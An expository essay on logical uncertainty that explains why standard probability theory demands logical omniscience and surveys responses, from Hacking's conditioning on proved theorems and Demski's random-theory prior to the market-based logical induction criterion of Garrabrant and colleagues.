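# Logical induction and what counts as evidence for an unproved mathematical sentence

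## Why probability theory has no place for evidence about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts a person already has. The usual example is a distant digit of π. The one-line definition of π fixes every digit, but people who haven't run the calculation can't say whether the 87,653rd digit is even or odd. Mathematicians are in much the same position with the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2. Nobody has proved or refuted it, but many mathematicians believe it and think they have reasons to. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have worked since at least 1950 on what could count as a reason to believe an unproved mathematical claim, and how much such a reason should change someone's opinion.

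*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs. She may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. Thinking longer won't help her then, and she has to find out how the coin landed. Or she may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and she has not worked it out. In that case she has nothing left to observe, but thinking longer would help. Most practical problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. Probability theory handles the coin well, using Bayes' rule to revise a probability after an observation, but its axioms do not allow any uncertainty about the digit.

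### Sentences, theories and proofs

The explanation uses a few terms from logic. A sentence is a statement in a formal language that is true or false once its symbols are interpreted. Examples are "7 > 1 + 1" and a formal version of "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". A theory is a set of axioms. The standard one for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms govern addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The last sentence on the list is a theorem. A theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation.

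PA either proves or refutes every claim about a particular digit of π, because anyone could write out the calculation as a proof. But Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed in the 1930s that if PA is consistent, some sentences are independent of it, meaning that PA neither proves nor refutes them.

A universal sentence (logicians write Π1) has the form "every number has property P", where a finite calculation can check P for any given number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. The twin prime conjecture as stated does not, because it requires another pair of twin primes beyond every number, and a search that has found no further pair might still find one if it ran longer. A false universal sentence has a counterexample, and the calculation that exhibits the counterexample is a refutation in PA. So a universal sentence that is independent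 of PA must be true. One example is the sentence that PA never proves a contradiction, provided that PA is consistent. Checked cases alone never prove a universal sentence, since infinitely many cases always remain.

### Coherence and logical omniscience

Write P(A) for the probability that a reasoner gives to the sentence A. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, states the standard conditions on such probabilities:

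- a logical truth has probability 1;
- a logical falsehood has probability 0;
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

When A and B cannot both be true, the last term is 0 and the probabilities add. For a reasoner who takes the axioms of PA as given, the first two conditions apply to all theorems of PA and all sentences that PA refutes. Probabilities that meet all the conditions are coherent.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes coherence in a second way. A completion of a theory assigns true or false to every sentence in the language, consistently with the axioms. A coherent reasoner spreads a total weight of 1 over the completions, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions in which it is true. A theorem is true in all of them, so its probability is 1. An independent sentence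 is true in some and false in others, so its probability may lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A coherent reasoner can therefore doubt sentences that no proof in the theory will ever settle, but must be certain of every theorem, even one whose proof nobody has found.

The difficulty takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose that A implies B. Then B can be true in two incompatible ways, together with A or without it, and "A and B" is equivalent to plain A. By addition,

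P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A),

so P(A) is at most P(B). Now let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that the digit really is a 7. PA then proves B, and any implication with a provable conclusion is itself provable, so A implies B. A coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation and B gets 0. The value of one in ten, which most people would give before calculating, is ruled out either way.

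Conditioning on a theorem also leaves a coherent reasoner's probabilities unchanged. To condition on B is to replace P(A) with P(A and B)/P(B). If B is a theorem, P(B) is 1 and the probability that A is true and B is false is 0, so P(A and B)/P(B) equals P(A). When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, and they ask how much they should raise it. A coherent reasoner whose axioms suffice for Zhang's proof would not raise it at all, because it already gave Zhang's theorem probability 1 before he proved it.

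Philosophers call this requirement of certainty about every logical truth logical omniscience. It did little harm in the problems to which people first applied Bayesian methods. Someone estimating the bias of a coin from twenty tosses can survey all the hypotheses and possible results, and the logical relations among them are plain. Pettigrew shows that the requirement quickly becomes unreasonable outside such cases. A first-year student has just learned to test formulas by truth tables, and her teacher asks her about Peirce's law, "if ((if p then q) implies p), then p". She starts out unsure and grows more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true. This seems sensible, but coherence requires her to be certain before she draws the first row.

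Good (1950) gave an early statement of the problem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, using the millionth digit of π. He thought it natural, at least for betting, to assign a probability of about one in ten to the digit being a 7, but conceded that his own theory, like most others, compelled him to reject that judgment. He suggested replacing the axiom that equivalent propositions have equal probabilities with one that applies only once the reasoner has *seen* that they are equivalent. Finding a contradiction in someone's beliefs then makes those beliefs unreasonable from that point on, but they may have been reasonable before. Good considered the problem more than a curiosity, observing that applied mathematicians routinely assume that a term of a convergent sequence is near the limit merely because the last three terms lie close together, and that chess players take similar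 short cuts.

The repair specifies when a constraint begins to apply, but gives no guidance before then. Garrabrant and colleagues make this criticism of later proposals of the same type. The reasoner still needs some way to choose a probability while the implication is unproved, and allowing any probability until the proof arrives is not much of a method. In their example, a program outputs one number on input 7. One sentence states that the output is 0, and another states that it is 1. Even someone without the resources to run the program can see that at most one of the sentences is true, and should give them probabilities that add up to no more than 1. Dropping coherence altogether is therefore no solution either, because a reasoner with no constraints until the output arrives could give both sentences 100% up to that moment.

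### The Dutch book argument

The best-known defence of coherence, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is based on betting. Someone who gives a sentence probability p should be willing to pay anything less than p dollars for a ticket that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of such bets, each acceptable on its own, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a reasoner gives 50% to the digit's being even and 60% to its being odd. A bookie sells her the first ticket for 49 cents and the second for 59. She pays $1.08 in total and exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 8 cents whatever the digit is. Ramsey and de Finetti argued that only coherent probabilities are safe from Dutch books, and that it is irrational to hold probabilities that are not.

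That bookie could exploit her without knowing the digit, because he only had to see that her two numbers add up to more than 1, which she could have seen herself. The same argument also applies when the bookie knows the digit and she doesn't. Suppose he has computed that it is a 7, and the reasoner sensibly gives a 90% probability to its being something else. She will pay 89 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is not a 7. The ticket is worthless in every logically possible world, because π has the same digits in all of them, so her loss counts as guaranteed. If the bet were on a coin that the bookie had secretly looked at, he could take her money just as easily, but that would not be called a Dutch book, because the coin could have landed the other way. Garrabrant and colleagues report that Ellery Eells concluded in 1990 that a bookie who knows one more logical fact than the reasoner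 can run a Dutch book against her. She is therefore safe only if she knows every logical fact.

A newer defence of coherence, due to James Joyce, appeals to accuracy instead of money. He argued that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some other set is closer to the truth in every possible world. This argument also faults the person who gives the digit a one in ten chance of being a 7. If it is a 7, then probability 1 is more accurate than probability 0.1 in every logically possible world. Both arguments depend on which worlds count as possible, and according to Pettigrew, the philosopher Ian Hacking saw in 1967 that one could expand the set to include worlds that the reasoner has not yet ruled out.

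Hacking was responding to a puzzle posed by the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π can comply with probability theory only by computing the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. Hacking thought the problem was entirely general rather than specific to π.

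Some philosophers still defend logical omniscience, at least as a requirement of ideal rationality; Pettigrew cites Declan Smithies as one. Pettigrew himself requires it only of agents with no limits on computation or memory. Accepting this ideal doesn't help us compare people who fall short of it. A person who gives a probability of one in ten to the digit being a 7 and a person who gives nine in ten both violate the requirement, and it doesn't explain why the first is plainly doing better.

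### Evidence short of proof

Mathematicians do rank unproved sentences, using several sorts of evidence, the simplest of which is checked cases. Every even number above 2 that anyone has tested is a sum of two primes, and people cite this in favour of Goldbach's conjecture. Corfield (2001) asks what sort of confirmation a vast number of such checks gives a universal statement about an infinite domain, a question that computers have made more pressing. In standard probability theory they give none, because each verified case, such as "100 is 3 + 97, and both are prime", is a theorem and so had probability 1 before anyone checked it.

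Related theorems, such as Zhang's bound, are another source of evidence, and so are frequencies among similar claims. About a tenth of the known digits of π are 7s, which seems a good reason, without better evidence, to assign a probability of one in ten to an unknown digit being a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues, who trace this idea to Savage, add that they would distrust the methods of anyone who was nearly sure, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 9.

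Heuristic estimates, by contrast, may involve no testing of cases. Near one million, roughly one number in fourteen is prime. There are half a million ways to split a million into two parts, and if whether one part is prime had no bearing on whether the other is, at least about 2,500 of those splits would consist of two primes. The estimate grows for larger even numbers, so a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture among very large numbers would be a very unlikely coincidence. Nobody has shown that the two parts behave independently, so this is not a proof, but many people find it more persuasive than the list of checked cases. A mathematician's track record can also count as evidence. If most of her earlier conjectures were later proved, her colleagues will take the next one seriously before they have seen any argument for it.

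There are three proposed accounts of what should change a reasoner's confidence in a sentence she has not proved. For a Bayesian who follows Hacking, evidence is a newly proved theorem, which the reasoner can condition on because she was not already certain of it. In logical induction, proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues, probabilities are prices in a market for sentences, and evidence is any pattern that a trader with limited computing time could exploit for unlimited profit if the prices continued not to reflect it. On the third account, evidence is an explicit heuristic argument, a step-by-step estimate like the one for Goldbach's conjecture, which treats the parts of a problem as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

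## Proved theorems as data for a Bayesian reasoner

Hacking set out his repair in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). As Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, he and some later authors require P(A) to be at most P(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B. Before then, a reasoner may be more confident in A than in B. Once she has a proof, she conditions on it as she would on the result of a coin toss.

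This view has several advantages. The same rule covers both kinds of uncertainty, so someone who is unsure about a program's input, and also about what the program does with it, needs only one set of probabilities. Anyone can check a proof, so two people can agree on what the evidence is even if they disagree about what it supports. The order of discovery doesn't matter, because the probability of A becomes P(A and B and D)/P(B and D) whether the reasoner conditions on B or D first. And many of the facts that mathematicians cite as evidence, from "100 is 3 + 97, and both are prime" to Zhang's bound on the gaps between primes, are theorems, so a reasoner who was not already certain of them can learn from them.

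### An example with three sentences

Consider a student who has opinions about three sentences:

- A: every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture);
- B: every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes;
- C: the twin prime conjecture.

The three sentences can be true or false in eight combinations. The student hasn't noticed any logical relation among them, so she gives every combination some probability. She suspects that A and C both depend on how irregularly the primes are scattered, and therefore puts extra probability on the combinations in which A and C are both true or both false.

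| A | B | C | Before | After she proves that A implies B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 30% | 37.5% |
| true | true | false | 10% | 12.5% |
| true | false | true | 16% | 0 |
| true | false | false | 4% | 0 |
| false | true | true | 6% | 7.5% |
| false | true | false | 10% | 12.5% |
| false | false | true | 4% | 5% |
| false | false | false | 20% | 25% |

Adding up the rows in which each sentence is true gives her starting probabilities: 60% for A, 56% for B and 56% for C.

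Then she notices that A implies B. Subtracting 3 from any odd number above 5 gives an even number above 2. If A is true, that even number is the sum of two primes, so adding the 3 back gives a sum of three primes. She therefore strikes out the two rows in which A is true and B is false, which removes 20% of the weight, and divides every other row by 0.8 so that the total is 100% again. B rises from 56% to 70%. A falls from 60% to 50% because it implies B, which she doubted. C plays no part in the proof, but it falls from 56% to 50% because she considered it more likely if A is true.

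Now suppose she hears of a proof of B, such as the one Harald Helfgott announced in 2013. She strikes out the two remaining rows in which B is false and rescales again, which raises A to 71% and C to 64%. A theorem about odd numbers has made her more confident in Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture, although it settles neither. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to make the same kind of judgment about Zhang's theorem.

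### Weights on complete theories

A table for n sentences has 2ⁿ rows, so no finite table can cover a formal language, which has infinitely many sentences. A row that settled every sentence consistently with the axioms would be a completion of the theory. PA has uncountably many completions, and each might have a weight of 0, so the reasoner has to put weights on sets of completions instead. Mathematicians call such an assignment a measure if the weights of non-overlapping sets add up, even for an infinite sequence of sets. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that coherent probabilities on sentences are equivalent to a measure with total weight 1 on the completions, because each determines the other.

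*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) gives a short proof for PA. One direction is easy, because assigning each sentence the total weight of the completions in which it is true always gives coherent probabilities.

For the other direction, we start with coherent probabilities and give the set of completions in which A is true the weight P(A). The only difficulty is to show that the weights are countably additive. This requires them to approach 0 along any list of stronger and stronger sentences that no completion satisfies all at once. Such a list, together with PA, leads to a contradiction. A proof of the contradiction has finitely many lines, so it uses only finitely many sentences from the list. The strongest of these already contradicts PA, so it and every later sentence have probability 0.

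Conditioning on B removes every completion in which B is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest. A reasoner who starts with only completions of PA learns nothing from a theorem of PA, because the theorem is already true in all of them. To learn from it, she has to start with completions of something weaker. Suppose her completions only have to obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and she treats a sentence like "every number has property F" as a single unit. Then the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 in some of her completions, a 3 in others, and both in some. Calculating the digit lets her remove most of them.

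### Demski's random theories

Gaifman's result leaves the choice of weights open. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed a specific choice. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner holds before she conditions on anything, and Demski's prior comes from a random process that builds a theory one sentence at a time:

1. Draw a sentence at random by choosing its symbols one after another, each with a fixed probability. Long sentences need more choices, so any particular long sentence is less likely to come up than a short one.
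2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far. Otherwise throw it away.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process keeps it at some point.

Suppose that the process keeps "A implies B" and then "not B". It must then reject A, because adding A would produce a contradiction. "Not A" follows from what the process has kept, so it can never be rejected, and since it has the same chance of being drawn every time, it will turn up eventually. The same argument shows that the probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts anything consistent, so the process eventually keeps it with probability 1. If A implies B and the process has kept A, it will also keep B, so P(B) is at least P(A). Short sentences tend to arrive early, before anything can contradict them, so simple theories get more weight than complicated ones.

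Mercier and colleagues use an older, non-random version of this process, which goes through all sentences in a fixed order. It adds each sentence unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. This produces a single completion, so all probabilities are 0 or 1 and conditioning never changes them. Mercier and colleagues get intermediate probabilities by averaging over several completions built from different starting points, while Demski gets them by randomizing the order of the sentences.

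### What a computer can calculate

No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because no general method decides whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski instead builds many sample theories and searches each for contradictions for a limited time. To estimate the probability of A, the program draws sentences until either A or "not A" turns up. After each draw, it spends time t trying to derive a contradiction from the sentences it has kept, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. It records whether the sample ended with A or "not A", increases t, and starts a new sample. Every contradiction can be found in finite time, so undetected ones become rarer as t grows, and Demski proves that the proportion of samples ending with A approaches the exact probability.

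In this calculation, proved theorems take the form of contradictions that the search finds. Each contradiction rules out some theories that the program might otherwise have counted. The exact prior is logically omniscient, so only the estimates can represent a reasoner who has more to learn.

A program can't do much better than this kind of slow approach. Suppose a program could calculate coherent probabilities over PA to any accuracy. It could then go through the sentences of the language in order and, at each step, choose either the sentence or its negation, whichever it first confirms to have a positive probability together with everything chosen before. At least one always does, so the program never gets stuck. Any finite number of the chosen sentences have a positive joint probability and so can't contradict PA, which makes the whole list a completion of PA. But it follows from the work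 of Gödel and Rosser that no program can list a completion of PA. Mercier and colleagues use this argument to show that coherent probabilities over PA are never computable. A program also can't produce estimates that only ever rise towards the right value. Subtracting such an estimate for "not A" from 1 would give an upper bound for the probability of A, the estimate for A would give a lower bound, and the two would close in on the exact value.

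Mercier and colleagues conclude that such probabilities have no practical use, because the reasoner can never tell whether her current estimate is close to the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. They contrast this with statistics, where researchers often rely on results that hold only for very large samples, but usually know how fast the error shrinks. This is a serious objection to using full coherence over PA as a working standard. It does not affect the student with three sentences, who can finish the arithmetic for her eight-row table, but her method ignores every logical relation she hasn't found.

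### Priors that allow for universal claims

Demski's prior gives a positive probability to every consistent sentence, since any of them might be drawn first. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) sets further requirements. It asks what probabilities other sentences should have, given the probabilities of some sentences. The answer should reduce to ordinary deduction when the given probabilities are all 0 or 1, and it should let a reasoner become confident in a general claim by learning its instances.

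Hutter and colleagues impose two conditions for this. First, the probability of "every number has property F" must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Second, every sentence that could be true must have a positive probability, because conditioning can never raise a probability of 0. In some interpretations of a formal language, a general claim fails only for objects that no expression in the language names. The first condition gives these interpretations no weight, so the second covers only sentences that are true in at least one other interpretation.

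Hutter and colleagues construct probabilities that meet the conditions by putting weights on interpretations. One simple way is to list all the sentences that the second condition covers and choose one suitable interpretation for each. The first interpretation gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which it is true, so every sentence on the list gets at least the weight of its own interpretation.

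Hutter and colleagues also let a reasoner use information other than proved theorems, such as that the sentence "the coin will land heads" has probability 1/2. They choose the probabilities that fit the information and differ least from the prior, using relative entropy, a standard measure of difference. Conditioning is the special case in which the information is that a sentence has probability 1.

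Their prior is even further from computable than Demski's. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no program can approximate it, citing a 2013 theorem by Will Sawin and Demski.

### Why a universal sequence predictor is not enough

Ray Solomonoff introduced a well-known prior in the 1960s for predicting data of any kind, and using it for mathematics would avoid the need to devise a new one. It assigns each string of bits the probability that a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other, will produce output beginning with that string when its input is random coin tosses. Specialists call this a universal semimeasure rather than a measure because some inputs make the computer stop printing, so the probabilities of the next bit being 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. The prior is useful because it needs at most a fixed amount more evidence than any given computable predictor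 to reach the same conclusion. To apply it to mathematics, we can number all the sentences of a language and let the nth bit be 1 if the nth sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

Demski saw two difficulties. The definition doesn't connect the bits with logic, so after conditioning on A the predictor still gives some probability to "not A". The computer also has to print the bits in order, but a search for proofs may settle sentence 900 long before sentence 12, and it never settles some sentences.

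A reasoner might try to fix this herself. Each day she could take in a few more of PA's infinitely many axioms and rule out the bit sequences she finds to contradict logic or those axioms. The sequences she never rules out are the completions of PA. If they had a positive total probability, a computer using coin tosses would have some chance of printing a completion of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this is impossible, so coin tosses don't get around the obstacle that Gödel and Rosser found. The total probability of the remaining sequences must therefore fall towards 0. Conditioning on the axioms means dividing by that total, so the reasoner's probability for a sentence becomes a ratio of two numbers that both approach 0, and it may never converge.

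Demski's prior avoids this collapse. His language has an unlimited supply of extra symbols, which let a single sentence imply all the axioms of PA. That sentence has some chance of being drawn first, so the axioms together have a positive probability. The priors differ because Demski's program drops a sentence when it finds a contradiction, while Solomonoff's computer can't take back a bit once it has printed it. Demski compares his prior with a modified predictor that lets programs print bits in any order and excludes any program that prints conflicting bits. He conjectures, without a full proof, that each needs at most a constant multiple of the evidence the other does. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later variant by Benja Fallenstein, Demski and a co-author, which draws random programs instead of random sentences.

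### A mathematician with a finite memory

Garrabrant and colleagues group Hacking's paper with a 2014 report by the computer scientist Paul Christiano on inference without logical omniscience. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013) describes work by Christiano, Hahn and others at a workshop in December 2013. They imagine a mathematician who can consider only a finite set of sentences. Her probabilities must add up correctly within this set. She has to give two equivalent sentences the same probability only if she can write the proof of their equivalence using sentences from the set, so she may doubt any theorem whose proof needs sentences outside it. She conditions on each new axiom she adopts, and she can enlarge the set over time.

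Many priors satisfy these rules, and the group wanted to find the best one. It should be computable, with a quick way to approximate the effect of a new axiom. As the set grows to include the whole language, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which sentences joined the set. A sentence of length n that the rules don't refute should have a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. A mathematician who learns that 90% of a long list of sentences are true should assign each one a probability of about 90%, unless she has a logical reason not to.

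Christiano noticed that Demski's prior seems to fail this last test. Suppose the random process has already kept the sentence "exactly nine of these ten sentences are true", where the ten are otherwise unrelated and each is as long as its negation. The first of the ten to come up is as likely to be negated as not, so its probability is 50% when it should be 90%. Hahn's example has 10¹⁰⁰ sentences, of which exactly 90% are true. A fair coin in effect decides about the first 2 × 10⁹⁹ to come up. By then the permitted falsehoods are used up, so all the other sentences must be true. If the sentences came up in a random order, each would still have a 90% chance of being true overall. But short sentences tend to come first, so they get about 50%. A reasoner with this prior therefore expects short sentences to be frequent exceptions to any general trend, for no mathematical reason.

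The workshop produced ideas for a better prior, but Hahn says none was complete. Christiano suggested choosing the most evenly spread coherent probabilities, with more weight on short sentences. Hahn thought it more promising to change the evidence by conditioning on the claim that a sentence drawn from the list, with short ones more likely to be drawn, has a 90% chance of being true. The current language can't express that claim because it has no terms for the chances of drawing each sentence.

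### Probabilities before the proof

Different priors can lead to different conclusions from the same theorems. A second student might also start with 60% for A and 56% for B, but treat them as independent. When she too discovers that A implies B, her probability for A falls to about 46%. When she hears of the proof of B, it goes back up to exactly 60%. She has learned that a consequence of Goldbach's conjecture is true, but she is no more confident in the conjecture than when she began, whereas the first student ended at 71%.

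Both students conditioned correctly. Once B is certain, no row can have A true and B false, so learning "A implies B" changes nothing, and the final probability of A is P(A and B)/P(B) from the original table. For the first student this is 40/56, because she already thought that A and B tended to be true together. For the second it is 60%. The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed giving the reasoner separate opinions about which sentences imply which, so that finding an implication could itself count as evidence. The reasoner would then need prior probabilities for those implications too.

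Hacking's rule permits both tables, and it would permit a third in which the proof of B made Goldbach's conjecture less likely. Once someone proves or refutes a conjecture, everyone who conditions on the result gives the conjecture probability 1 or 0, whatever their prior. Nobody has proved or refuted the twin prime conjecture, so how much Zhang's theorem should raise a mathematician's confidence in it depends on how she thought the two were related before Zhang proved his theorem.

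## The logical induction criterion: a market that cannot be exploited

Hacking's rule covers how a reasoner should respond to a proof, but it leaves her earlier opinions to her prior. Logical induction puts its requirement on the whole infinite sequence of her daily opinions. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the sequence meets the logical induction criterion if nobody with limited computing time could make unlimited money by betting against it.

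"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner as filling in a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. On day n she writes her probabilities in column n. This avoids having to decide what she "already knows". Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a long sum, and it is unclear whether they know that the sum is even before they count. In the spreadsheet, all that matters is what she has written in the cell by that day. If she notices that the answer depends on whether the number of ones is even, she can program a computer to fill in many of these cells.

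### Theorems and plausible worlds

The reasoner gets her theorems from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, … in which each set includes all of the previous one. Dₙ holds the theorems available on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters, so a theorem whose shortest proof is a million characters long first appears on day one million. Garrabrant and colleagues also compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

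A world is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences of the language. Some worlds are absurd, such as one that makes both a sentence φ and "not φ" true. A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. These rules treat a sentence like "every number has property F" as a single unit, so a world can stay plausible for a long time before a proof exposes a contradiction in it.

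Suppose the process hasn't yet produced anything about φ and ψ. Some plausible worlds make both true, some make only one true, and some make both false. When "φ or ψ" enters Dₙ, the worlds that make both false are ruled out permanently, because the sets Dₙ only grow. If the process lists the theorems of PA, the worlds that remain plausible forever are exactly the completions of PA.

A world covers infinitely many sentences, so nobody can inspect all of it. But a program can use a truth table to check any finite part of it against the finite set Dₙ, which is enough to value any finite collection of bets.

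### Prices, orders and traders

A pricing is a computable rule that gives every sentence a price, a fraction between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day. The price of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. If the price is 0.5, anyone may buy a share in φ from her for 50 cents or sell her one for the same amount. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

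An order is a list of shares to buy and sell. For example, 3φ − 2ψ means "buy three shares in φ and sell two in ψ". If φ costs 40 cents on day 7 and ψ costs 30, the purchase costs $1.20 and the sale brings in 60 cents. Including the cash, the trade is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. A trade is worth zero at the day's prices, so a trader can gain only if the shares turn out to be worth more or less than those prices.

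A trading strategy for day n has the same form, except that the number of shares may depend on the prices up to and including that day. One example from Garrabrant and colleagues trades φ against "not not φ". It buys a number of shares in φ equal to the price of "not not φ" minus the price of φ, and sells the same number in "not not φ". If φ costs 30 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, the strategy buys a fifth of a share in φ for 6 cents and sells a fifth of a share in "not not φ" for 10. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the shares cancel out and the trader keeps 4 cents whether or not φ is true.

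A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a single program produces the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial such as n³ + 100. The time limit applies only to writing down the strategy, which is a formula with the prices as unknowns. The market supplies their values, so a trader can respond to prices that it could never have calculated itself. Garrabrant and colleagues say that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition, and a later section discusses the objections to it.

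### What it means to exploit a market

Traders need no starting capital and may run up debts, so the definition of exploitation has to distinguish a trader that has found a fault in the prices from one that has merely gambled heavily. The distinction is based on the trader's worth in every plausible world on every day.

Let Tᵢ(φ) be the number of shares in φ that the trader buys on day i, with a minus sign if it sells them. Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in the world W and 0 if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues give the plainest formula in an early draft. On day n, the trader's worth according to W is the sum of

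Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ))

over all sentences φ and all days i up to n. Each term is the number of shares multiplied by the gain on each one. We then collect the results into one set:

{worth on day n according to W : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n}.

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. This means the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, on any day and in any world still plausible on that day, while its possible gains have no limit.

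The first worked example in the 2016 paper is a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share every day. Suppose the sentence enters the deductive process on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, and it would lose all of that in any plausible world where 1 + 1 = 2 is false. On day 100 those worlds are ruled out, so the trader's shares, bought for $50, are worth $100 in every remaining plausible world. It gains another 50 cents each day after that. Its possible loss never exceeded $49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. A later proof would raise the amount at risk, but that amount would still be finite, so the trader would still exploit the market.

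By contrast, a trader doesn't exploit the market if it buys a share each day, at 25 cents, in a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. Each share gains 75 cents in some plausible worlds and loses 25 cents in others, and no theorem will ever rule out either outcome. As the trader keeps buying, its possible losses grow without limit, along with its possible gains.

A trader can also fail to exploit the market despite a long run of profitable trades. Suppose it buys 10 shares at a low price and sells them at a higher one, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. Every round makes a profit, but before each sale the trader has more money at risk than its earlier profits can cover. Its worth therefore has no lower bound, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market. It could fix this by keeping its holdings small.

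### Profit without a proof

In the second example, PA proves "φ or ψ" but never proves φ or ψ individually. A share in φ costs 20 cents and a share in ψ costs 30. A trader buys ten of each for $5.

| φ | ψ | Value of the shares | Worth after paying $5 | Plausible after the proof of "φ or ψ"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | $0 | −$5 | no |
| true | false | $10 | +$5 | yes |
| false | true | $10 | +$5 | yes |
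| true | true | $20 | +$15 | yes |

Before the proof, the trader could lose as much as $5 or gain as much as $15. The proof removes the first row, which leaves the trader at least $5 ahead in every plausible world, although neither of the sentences it bought will ever be a theorem. If prices never change and the trader repeats the purchase every day, its guaranteed profit grows without limit. The trader has found an arbitrage, a set of trades that together make money however the sentences turn out.

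A simpler rule would pay out $1 on a share when someone proves the sentence and nothing until then. As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) explain in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, a market with this rule would estimate the chance that a sentence will be proved, not the chance that it is true. Shares in an independent sentence and its negation would both end up worthless, because neither can be proved, even though their probabilities should add up to 1. Valuing shares in plausible worlds prevents this, because each plausible world makes exactly one of φ and "not φ" true. One share in φ and one in "not φ" are therefore worth $1 together from the first day. If each costs 40 cents, a trader can buy the pair every day for 80 cents and gain 20 cents each time.

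### The criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, describes the condition as requiring that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. Levine gives the example of a program that can read another program's code and has to decide whether to cooperate with it. The first program may need some degree of confidence about what the other will do before it can prove anything, and the price of the sentence "the other program cooperates" could provide this.

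The criterion allows traders to make money. A trader may earn a million dollars from a logical inductor, provided that its plausible worth has an upper bound or that it takes on unlimited risk.

### Why orders must vary continuously with prices

The definition of a trading strategy also requires the number of shares to be a continuous function of the prices, so that a small enough change in price changes the order only slightly. Without this requirement, no logical inductors would exist.

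The reason is that some sentences are about the market. Prices are the output of a program, so the language of PA can describe them, and a technique of Gödel's lets a sentence refer to itself. For every day n there is a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents. A share of χₙ is therefore underpriced at 49 cents, because χₙ is then true and the share is worth $1, and overpriced at 50 cents, because χₙ is then false and the share is worth nothing.

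A trader whose orders could change abruptly as the price changes would be able to exploit every market, however sensible the prices. Suppose it buys one share in χₙ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. At 49 cents it buys and gains 51 cents. At 50 cents it sells and keeps the 50 cents. It gains at least 50 cents at every possible price, and never risks more than 50 cents on a bet. Anyone can settle χₙ by calculating the day's price, so the deductive process will eventually prove or refute it. If the trader waits for each bet to be settled before making the next, its total risk stays small while its profits grow without limit.

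A continuous trader can't do this. It might buy a full share at 49 cents or less, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between, so that it does nothing at exactly 50 cents. Any continuous rule that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the market can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest thinking of traders as seeing prices with only finite precision. If a price is close enough to 50 cents, the trader can't reliably tell which side of 50 cents it is on, so it can't count on the jump from worthless to $1.

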